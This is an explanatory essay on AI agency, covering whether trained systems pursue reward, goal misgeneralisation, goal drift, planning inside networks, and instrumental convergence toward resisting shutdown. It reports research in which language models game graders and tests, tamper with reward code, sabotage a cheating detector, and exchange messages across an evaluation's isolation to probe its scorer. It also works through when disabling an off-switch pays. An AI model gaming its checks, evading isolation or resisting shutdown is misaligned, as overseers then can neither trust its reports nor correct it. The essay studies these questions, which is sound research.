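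The first reply is stronger. An agent that must discover new goals as it works needs feedback to learn from, and it may come to value that feedback. The second depends on future systems coming close to maximising reward across a very wide range of situations, which Turner doubts. A system could also do very well because it cares about tasks that people usually reward.

Part of the disagreement is verbal. Cohen says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others say that it just wants to win, and he regards these as the same claim. The two sides still disagree about how strongly training favours the intended goal over the signal that indicates whether it has been achieved, and a more careful definition of "reward" can't settle that.

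### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on the question concern a third possibility, in which the system learns neither the task nor an interest in reward. Lauro Langosco and other researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agents got a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

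Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. The CoinRun agents show the difference between being trained with reward and being motivated by it. Reward shaped their behaviour, but an agent that sought reward, and knew that the coin brought it, would have gone to the coin.

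These results, first published in 2021, come from small networks that could not have understood their training. Cohen discusses a nearly identical example, with a star in place of the coin, and says that a more advanced agent would keep both explanations in mind. It would try one, see whether a reward followed and adjust. He adds that the agent may be unable to do this in some of the experiments, because it no longer sees its reward during the test. The same applies to a language model after its training ends, unless something in its surroundings, such as a test result, gives it similar information.

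### Language models that game their tests

Language models often find ways to pass a test without doing the work. A model asked for a program that passes certain checks may write code that recognises each check and prints the expected answer. Many readers took such behaviour as evidence against Turner. He replies that people use "reward hacking" to mean both finding an unintended way to satisfy a specification and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. His essay was about the second, and he thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is the first.

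Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* similarly distinguishes reward hacking, where maximising a simplified reward leads to unexpected and often undesirable behaviour, from wireheading, where an agent manipulates its reward signal. Reward hacking can do damage without wireheading. In one of Neth's examples, a world has 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, and its overall value is the sum, 6. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of the other. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse overall, even though nobody has tampered with the measurement.

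To identify a model's goal, researchers have to distinguish at least three possibilities: completing the task, getting a good score from whoever is checking, and receiving the reward used in training. Few experiments separate all three.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks where it could game the scoring in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, then gave it a task where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited the code in fewer than one trial in 500. This is direct evidence about tampering, and it fits Turner's view. But a model might also leave the code alone because it fails to notice the opportunity, or because earlier training taught it to behave well.

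In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model had access to the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When it had to make a program run faster, for example, it searched the scoring software for an answer that the software had already calculated. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

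So o3 was not simply misunderstanding its instructions, which counts against the idea that it only wanted to do the task as the user intended. It may have wanted a good score or wanted reward, and the result fits either explanation. It may also have acted out of habit, since a model rewarded in training for passing tests could look for ways to pass them without any further aim.

In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming simple graders on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and short programs, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to game graders in new situations. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote ones that gave high rewards for any output. This is closer to seeking reward than anything o3 did. Yet the models learned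 it by copying text, without any reward in this stage of training, so a system can apparently pick up an interest in reward, or at least an imitation of one, from text about systems that have it.

Researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that were vulnerable to those methods. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. Asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

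In another version of the experiment, published with the first in November 2025, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions rewarded much the same behaviour, but the instructions changed what else the model learned. This supports Turner's view that reward reinforces whatever thinking led to it, and that reward alone does not determine the resulting goals. The results don't show whether either model wanted reward. The model might have sabotaged a detection tool to protect future rewards, but it might equally have done so because it had learned to act the part of a dishonest assistant.

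Turner points out that even a model's written reasoning may not show whether it seeks reward. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may mean only that it is trying to do well, may be repeating what it has read about AI, or may want reward as a means to something else.

In 2022 Turner argued that an interest in reward would come too late to dominate, because a system would know nothing about reward early in training. He now considers reward optimisers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unprompted. He changed his view because language models have read about reward before anyone rewards them, so they already have something like the weight c in the cleaning robot example. They have also read many stories in which clever machines pursue reward at all costs, and might come to act like those machines. Turner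 would accept that he was wrong if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having taught it to.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a striking recent case of agents investigating how they were graded. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in an evaluation of hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

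That finding makes it unlikely that the agents cared only about the exercise they had been given. It is consistent with wanting to score well, but an agent keen to complete the exercise might also want to know what counted as success. Many of the agents had adopted the goal from another agent, so some may have been cooperating without much interest in the score. An evaluation score is a reward in the technical sense only if the developers use it to change the weights, and an agent could try hard to get a good score without caring whether it was used for training.

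## What do planning, persistence and other properties add to the definition?

Many writers have added properties to the two-part definition because it puts a thermostat in the same class as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they don't agree on which properties to add. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds the same disagreement among companies that sell agents. In their definitions, OpenAI emphasises that the system completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own steps and tool use.

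### Longer lists

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered a weak and a strong notion of agency. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system that runs without someone directing it (autonomy), communicates (social ability), responds to what it perceives (reactivity) and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). The strong notion adds capacities usually associated with people, such as knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion.

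AI researchers mostly kept the weak notion. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think this was a mistake, because autonomy and goal-directedness leave out much of what people recognise as agency in one another. They require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable. An action is explainable in their sense if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it, so that someone who knew them could explain what the agent did.

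Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde start from living things instead, and require an agent to have individuality, asymmetry and norms. A bacterium has individuality because it maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. It meets the asymmetry condition because it regulates its exchanges with those surroundings, for instance by swimming towards sugar rather than drifting. It has norms because it can succeed or fail at staying alive, which is its own standard. A thermostat has no standard of its own, because a person sets its target temperature. This account explains what makes a goal the system's own, but it excludes every AI system in use today, including those that can break into other people's computers.

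Richard Ngo wants to know which AI systems might seek power over people. He lists six traits, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
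- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams, but it has little of the other five traits. People have all six, though they are often not fully coherent.

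In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung also treats agency as a matter of degree and describes five dimensions of it. Goal-directedness means, at minimum, aiming for some state in many different situations and trying to maintain it when something disturbs it. Bacteria meet this minimum, but a pocket calculator doesn't. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted, and a highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without going through someone else. Planning depends on how far ahead a system can look. The most demanding dimension is intentionality, or acting for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and reject them.

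Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use four dimensions to decide how closely to govern different AI systems: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose three dimensions for language-model agents in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without asking for help. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal by trying new strategies when old ones fail.

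The table below applies these accounts to the six test cases. The writers discuss only some of the cases, so they might dispute some of the entries.

| | Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | Ngo | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No traits | No dimensions | No goal, no autonomy | Outside their scope |
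| Thermostat | Reacts, but takes no initiative | No; people set its standard | Hardly any | Minimal goal; acts directly on the room | One simple goal, no generality | Outside their scope |
| Chess program | Pursues a goal, but hardly communicates | No | Planning and consequentialism, on a board only | Has a goal; low efficacy; planning counts only if learned | Harder goal, no generality | Outside their scope |
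| Recommender system | Reacts; little initiative | No | Little planning | Minimal goal; affects people through what they see | Wide influence, little generality | Outside their scope |
| Model that answers one question | Communicates, but waits for a prompt | No | Possibly none | Minimal goal; no autonomy or efficacy | General, but low autonomy and efficacy | Little independence or persistence |
| Language-model agent with tools | All four, once started | No; does not maintain itself | Most, in varying degrees | Goals, efficacy and planning; reasons uncertain | Fairly high on all four | Varies between systems |

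### Where the lists disagree

Barandiaran and his co-authors count a bacterium, but not a language-model agent, as an agent. The language-model agent is more of an agent by Ngo's traits, because it may make long plans and the bacterium makes none. These verdicts reflect different purposes. The bacterium is a good starting point for studying how goals arise in nature, but can be ignored by someone worried about what AI will do.

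Dung and Ngo have a less obvious disagreement about planning. Dung counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned that some things are useful for getting others. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's search by hand, so it seems not to count, even though it looks far ahead. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that has learned to give up a small reward now for a larger one later does qualify, as a minimal planner. On Ngo's account, Deep Blue plans far more than the simple agent does. Requiring learning makes sense if agency means that the behaviour belongs to the system and not to its designer, but it makes less sense for predicting what the system will do, since a hand-written search can find a surprising move as well as a learned one can.

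Writers also use "autonomy" in different senses. A language-model agent that works all night on a customer's request has a high degree of independent operation, as Boddy and Joseph define it, because it carries on without asking. Dung would note that it did nothing until somebody prompted it. Wilson and colleagues hold that an action performed on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, even if nobody interferes for a long time, because it follows the other's intentions. A company could therefore truthfully say that this agent is autonomous or that it isn't, depending on which definition it used.

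Ngo counts flexibility towards agency, while Boddy and Joseph count rigidity. These views are compatible if an agent is flexible about means and rigid about ends, like a climber who will try any route to the same summit. But Boddy and Joseph also count a fixed preference for certain approaches to a problem as rigidity. A programming agent that insists on rewriting everything in one language would therefore score higher on their scale, but lower on Ngo's if it kept doing so after the approach stopped working.

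### Goals without plans

A system can pursue a goal without planning. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, can pick a move without searching ahead, much as an experienced cyclist leans into a bend without calculating.

Dung uses a distinction from psychology between habitual and goal-directed control. Under habitual control, a system stores how good each action has been. Under goal-directed control, it stores what each action leads to and, separately, how valuable each outcome is, and then combines the two:

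value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose a hungry mouse has two levers. The left one always delivers cheese, worth 1, and the right one water, worth 0.5. Goal-directed and habitual control both make the mouse press left. Then the mouse eats its fill elsewhere, and cheese is now worth only 0.1. A goal-directed mouse compares 0.1 with 0.5 and presses right at once. A habitual mouse still has a value of 1 stored for the left lever. If each press moves the stored value halfway to the value of what the mouse gets, it falls to 0.55 after one press and 0.325 after two, so the mouse switches on the third press.

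Both mice end up at the right lever, but the habitual one has to make mistakes on the way. If a mistake cannot be undone, the mouse may never get there. Planning extends goal-directed control over several steps, so that a system can choose an action only because it makes a later one possible. The system can also find methods that nobody taught it. An assistant told to deliver a report by five o'clock could, on finding the email server down, look up the recipient's address and book a courier, even if it had never done so before. This also makes the system harder to supervise, because its designer cannot rely on a list of what it has learned to do.

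*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) makes this the main difference between modern agents and earlier autonomous software. Data centres use programs that run unsupervised for months, comparing the machines' actual state with the desired one and applying a series of corrections that engineers wrote in advance. A language-model agent instead composes a course of action when it is given a goal in ordinary words. Foster concedes that the line is not perfectly sharp, because a trained language model is also a fixed function while it is running, but he points out that nobody had to list the possible courses of action beforehand or supply a model of the task.

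### Looking for a plan inside a network

Behaviour alone is often poor evidence of planning, because a good habit can look like a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by a model-free method, so nobody had built planning into it, but it played as if it planned and did better when it had extra time before its first move.

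Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The system has to form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It has to evaluate them by predicting their consequences. And the plans have to influence what it does.

They looked for plans using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games, tested them on 1,000 others and compared them with probes that were given only the board. The probes that used the network's activity did far better. When combined, their predictions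 formed arrows across the board that usually traced a connected route from each box to a target.

The researchers then watched the network develop these routes. It worked on several at once, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes began with an obvious route that a wall blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became steadily more accurate predictions of its later moves.

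None of this proves that the plans cause the moves, because a network could contain a forecast of its behaviour that doesn't affect that behaviour. To test whether they do, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's internal activity to represent "never" on squares of the short route and a step towards the long one, then let it play. They did this in 200 levels with a choice of routes for the player and 200 with a choice of routes for a box.

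The researchers changed the network's plans in each of its three layers in turn. When they changed the plan for the player's path, the player took the longer route in 95%, 90% and 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Similar changes in random directions succeeded in roughly 30%. Changing the plan for a box succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random changes. The plans therefore guide the network's actions, though its plans for boxes are harder to overwrite.

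This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists largely of examples in which the network replaced a bad plan with a better one. The result shows that a training method without explicit planning can produce a system that plans, so calling a system "model-free" does not mean that it acts only from habit. However, Sokoban is unusually convenient to study, because each position in this network corresponds to a square on the board and the researchers therefore knew where to look. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

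Language models have no such map, but researchers have found signs of planning in them too. In 2025 a group at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", a word that would rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different rhyme, and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. This planning covered only one line of verse. For much longer tasks, such as a day's work, language-model agents usually write their plans as text, which is easier to read than a network's activity but may not be what drives their actions.

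### Keeping a goal, a memory and oneself

"Persistence" can mean keeping a goal, keeping a memory or keeping oneself in existence, and a system can do one of these without doing all three. A homing missile keeps the same target through every turn, but it needs almost no memory and destroys itself at the end. A hard disk keeps a record for years but has no goal. A bacterium keeps itself alive but remembers little.

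People usually keep their goals, remember what they have done and preserve themselves, but one can occur without the others. Someone with severe amnesia who keeps asking to go home has kept a goal but forgotten having asked. A soldier who dies holding a bridge has kept his goal but not preserved himself. Barandiaran and his co-authors consider self-maintenance essential to agency. Most of the other accounts require only that the system keep its goal, which it can do without resisting people who want to change it.

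Today's language-model agents keep their goals and memories largely in text. The software around the model stores the instructions and a record of the work, and feeds them back at each step. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) treats weak memory and weak goal pursuit as separate shortcomings of such systems. Adding a database of past events would improve memory, but an agent could still consult a perfect record and do something other than what it was asked.

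According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, an agent can also drift from its goal when it loses part of its record. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may compress older material and silently erase some of it. But memory seems not to be the main problem in Vending-Bench, a test described in the survey in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, yet every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovers. These collapses show no clear connection with how full the model's memory is.

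### Do language-model agents keep their goals?

The best-controlled experiments on this use a simulated investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told language models to manage the fund's portfolio with one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, that conflicted with another, such as maximising profit. Each step was one quarter of trading. News stories and emails from investors pressed the model towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch. They measured goal drift as how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal fell, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

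The four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The two models usually considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit under the plain instruction. The researchers could not tell whether the models preferred the environmental goal or the emails supporting it were more persuasive.

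In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back. This tests for intrinsification, where a system starts to treat a means as an end, like a charity that comes to raise money for its own sake. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words and word-fragments that models process). Models drifted more through inaction than through action. Those that bought the right new stocks often failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

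Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with random text, drift grew with the number of such answers. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern appears in the record of their earlier answers, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

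If this is right, a model could stay on course in a test that only applies pressure by repeating its first few choices, much as the habitual mouse keeps pressing the same lever. To show whether the model is pursuing a goal or repeating a routine, the test must also change the circumstances so that the goal requires different actions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure. But when they continued from the records of GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several carried on in the wrong direction. Some identified the right goal but did not fully act on it, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. Most of the models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room,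 where the task was to put insured patients first.

In another version, Menon and colleagues changed the official goal itself from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A simple measure of persistence would score this highly, even though it is a fault if the system is meant to do what its operators currently ask. A persistence score therefore means little unless it specifies which goal the system is supposed to keep.

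Agents can also fail by stopping too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked programming agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from software repositories, and a separate program checked the count. The agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items. When the tasks required 100, they succeeded in three of nine attempts under each condition. The agents had no competing goal and could find the items, but they did not reliably keep count and continue until they had enough.

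### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is an estimate of the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, where length is how long skilled people take to complete the same task. The model may finish far sooner than a person would, and METR does not observe how firmly it holds on to the goal. The time horizon therefore does not measure how long a system can stick to a goal, although it is sometimes interpreted that way.

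Horizons can grow even if attachment to goals stays the same. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is pⁿ, which falls to one half at about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at about 138 when p = 0.995. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, though the system was trying to complete the task in both cases. A system can also stay attached to a goal without having a long horizon. A thermostat may keep to its setting for twenty years but could not complete even a short programming task.

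The latest usable figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is from May 2026, when METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this is a lower limit. It has also described its June 2026 figures as not robust.

Evidence from very long tasks supports separating persistence from competence. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 3D computer games from an empty folder. The runs averaged about a thousand calls to a language model, and the longest took 14,407. Bai and colleagues report that the agents rarely lost track of the goal. But even the best of the four systems tested, which included GPT-6 Astra, scored only 64.7 out of 100 on whether the games did what the instructions required.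 The systems whose games people preferred were more likely to test the running game and not just its code. Reminding an agent of its goal will not help much if it is already trying to build a good game and still builds a mediocre one.

### Can the parts of agency come apart?

Dung treats planning, persistence and the other properties as separate dimensions of agency that systems can combine in different ways. Dung accepts that it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent, because each may be ahead on different dimensions. An alternative view is that these properties are required for agency, so a system without them at best imitates an agent.

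The idea of decomposed agency goes further by separating goals, the ability to act, understanding of the situation and the ability to plan, and allowing different systems to supply each. A route planner works out how to get to Leeds, but its user supplies the goal of going there. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, plans and actions, while the goal comes from the patient's wishes. In the game-building experiment, a written specification set the goal, one agent drew up a plan and another carried it out.

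These examples show that a planner doesn't need a lasting goal of its own. A locksmith can explain how he would break into a house without wanting to do it. But it may be hard to train a very good general planner without giving it aims that distort its advice, and nobody has established how often this would happen.

Foster gives the best reason for considering these properties together. He lists persistence over time, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in an open environment, and admits that each existed in earlier software. He thinks the new development is their combination in a single general-purpose system that can devise its own course of action. An idle planner on one computer and a list of goals on another do nothing, but connecting them to tools may produce something that works towards those goals for weeks. An inspector who tested each part separately could therefore approve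 them all without detecting the agent they form when combined.

This is a good reason to examine whole systems, but it doesn't make every property necessary for agency. Bacteria and AlphaGo's policy network pursue goals without planning, and a homing missile does so without preserving itself. Some persistence of the goal seems hardest to remove. If a system aimed at something for only an instant and never corrected its course, the aim would explain almost none of its behaviour. A definition could therefore require that a system pursue an objective through at least some disturbances, and use planning, memory and self-maintenance to distinguish kinds of agent.

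The dimensions may still affect one another. A plan for next week is useless to a system that will have dropped the goal by tomorrow, and a system that cannot change its methods will struggle to persist when the first one fails. This matters for Boddy and Joseph's proposal to give language-model agents a "slider" for each dimension. A probe would use the agent's internal activity to measure how rigid, independent or persistent it is, and software would push that activity up or down. An agent running a power station might be set to low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it does its job reliably and often asks for help. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the idea. If turning down independence also made the agent give up sooner, the operator could not combine low independence with high persistence.

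## When does maximising reward give a reason to resist correction?

Resistance to correction means acting to prevent one's own shutdown, modification or redirection. Most accounts of agency leave it out, but many people expect it from capable AI systems because a system can rarely achieve its goal once it is switched off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, including self-protection. Omohundro describes these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

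The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general. His thesis of instrumental convergence is that the same few means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These means include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine can have a reason to stay in existence without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a machine with a simple task has to keep running to complete it.

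### What a switch costs

Suppose a machine earns one point per step while it is running. After each step, its operator switches it off for good with probability p, and from then on it earns nothing. If it just does its work, its expected return V is one point now plus the discounted value of carrying on:

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The machine could instead spend its first step disabling the switch. It earns nothing in that step and one point in every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). Disabling the switch therefore pays if

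γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

which simplifies to γ > 1/(1 + √p). If p is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.76. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 9 points by disabling the switch and about 5.3 by leaving it alone. With a discount factor of 0.5, it gets 1 point by disabling the switch and 1.8 by leaving it alone, so it has no reason to interfere. If the operator uses the switch less often, the machine has to be more patient for disabling to pay. With p at 0.01, the threshold is about 0.91.

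Now suppose the points keep coming after shutdown, perhaps because another machine takes over and the reward depends only on whether the work gets done. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and disabling it only loses the first step's reward. The motive to disable the switch can disappear even if shutdown reduces the reward somewhat. With γ at 0.9 and p at 0.1, disabling it has no advantage once the machine gets about 0.8 points per step after shutdown.

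So the machine needs a long horizon, a reward that stops when the machine is switched off, a model of the world that includes the off switch, and a way of acting on the switch that loses less reward than being switched off would. AlphaZero's model includes only the board, so it has no switch in it. A recommender that considers only the next click lacks a long horizon, because its discount factor is effectively zero. A language-model agent with a day's work to do and access to the computer it runs on could meet all four conditions.

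The calculation also assumes that the machine chooses by comparing futures, but a machine trained with reward need not choose that way. If nobody ever switched it off during training, the training neither strengthened nor weakened any tendency to touch the switch. The behavioural reading doesn't show that the machine compares futures either, because that reading is true even of the twitching robot.

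### Counting goals

One example can't show that most goals favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) tries to prove a general result by studying how the best policy in a given environment changes as the reward varies. Alex Turner, who wrote it with Rohin Shah and others, later argued that reward is not what trained systems aim at.

Suppose a machine can end up either off or in one of three rooms, and then stays there for ever. If each of these four states is equally likely to carry the highest reward, staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

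The theorem holds even if the states are not equally likely to have the highest reward. Any four different rewards, such as 5 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of these, so in the other 18 a machine that maximises its long-run average reward stays on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most reshufflings of any given reward function.

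Their proof takes each reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms, which produces a reward function that makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore optimal for at least half of the reshufflings. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise this bound to at least three-quarters for an example with one shutdown state and three others. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

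Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the reward an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine stuck in one state can expect 0.5 per step, while a machine that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. A machine that avoids shutdown to keep more states available is seeking power in this sense, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

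### What the theorems leave out

These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems learn imperfect policies in environments they only partly observe. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that the paper alone should not significantly change estimates of real-world risk from AI. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later extended the analysis to goals that a system might learn in training. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, they argue that a system with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they assume that it has learned a goal and reasons from it.

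Counting reshufflings also gives each one equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

A less obvious limit is that the count depends on how one describes the outcomes. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, pointed out that Pac-Man might show the same blank "game over" screen however the game ended. All the endings would then be a single state, and Turner agreed that the most far-sighted agents might have no general preference for staying alive. He thought one could probably recover the result for slightly less patient agents.

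The preference also disappears if rewards can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Turner said that in this case, at least when nothing happens by chance, as many goals favour going left as going right in every situation. The same freedom lets an observer write a reward for the twitching robot. The power-seeking theorems therefore apply only if the way people build and train a system limits the goals it is likely to have.

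### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks Bostrom's argument confuses what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. An AI system that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources first. Turner gives a similar example of an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Upgrading its teleporter would increase its power, but for most goals it is better to go straight to the destination.

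Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This is compatible with the count of three cases in four, where staying on has an advantage because the machine can later choose which of the three rooms to enter. If a die chose the room instead, the machine would have to compare being off with the average of the three rooms, and random desires would favour each option half the time.

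Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that give her more choices later, but he denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette. Each round has a one-in-six chance of killing her, and if she survives she faces the same two options again. Sia is more likely to play, because playing may lead to more choices. He also warns that one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

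Gallow does agree with Bostrom that Sia will often keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and could first adopt new desires that would guarantee she chooses a. She can end up with her old desires and a, her old desires and b, or new desires and a. If each of these is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow accepts that she may therefore refuse to let people shut her down to change her desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

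Clark replies to Gallow that the case for resistance does not depend on goals being random. If a goal takes a week of running to achieve, shutting the machine down partway through the week makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. He concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength. The strength matters for predicting what a system will do, because a machine might lose a little by being shut down but lose more by spending time preventing it.

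Clark also argues that good intentions would not remove the incentive to resist correction. A system devoted to human welfare has no reason to kill people, but it might do more good, by its own standards, if the few people in charge of its switch never used it. It could persuade them not to use it, or make itself indispensable, without harming anyone. Someone looking for resistance to correction should therefore look for these tactics as well as sabotage of the switch. But Clark makes an exception for a system that expects human intervention to correct its mistakes.

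### A maximiser that keeps its switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system. A robot's objective is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan immediately, tell her the plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

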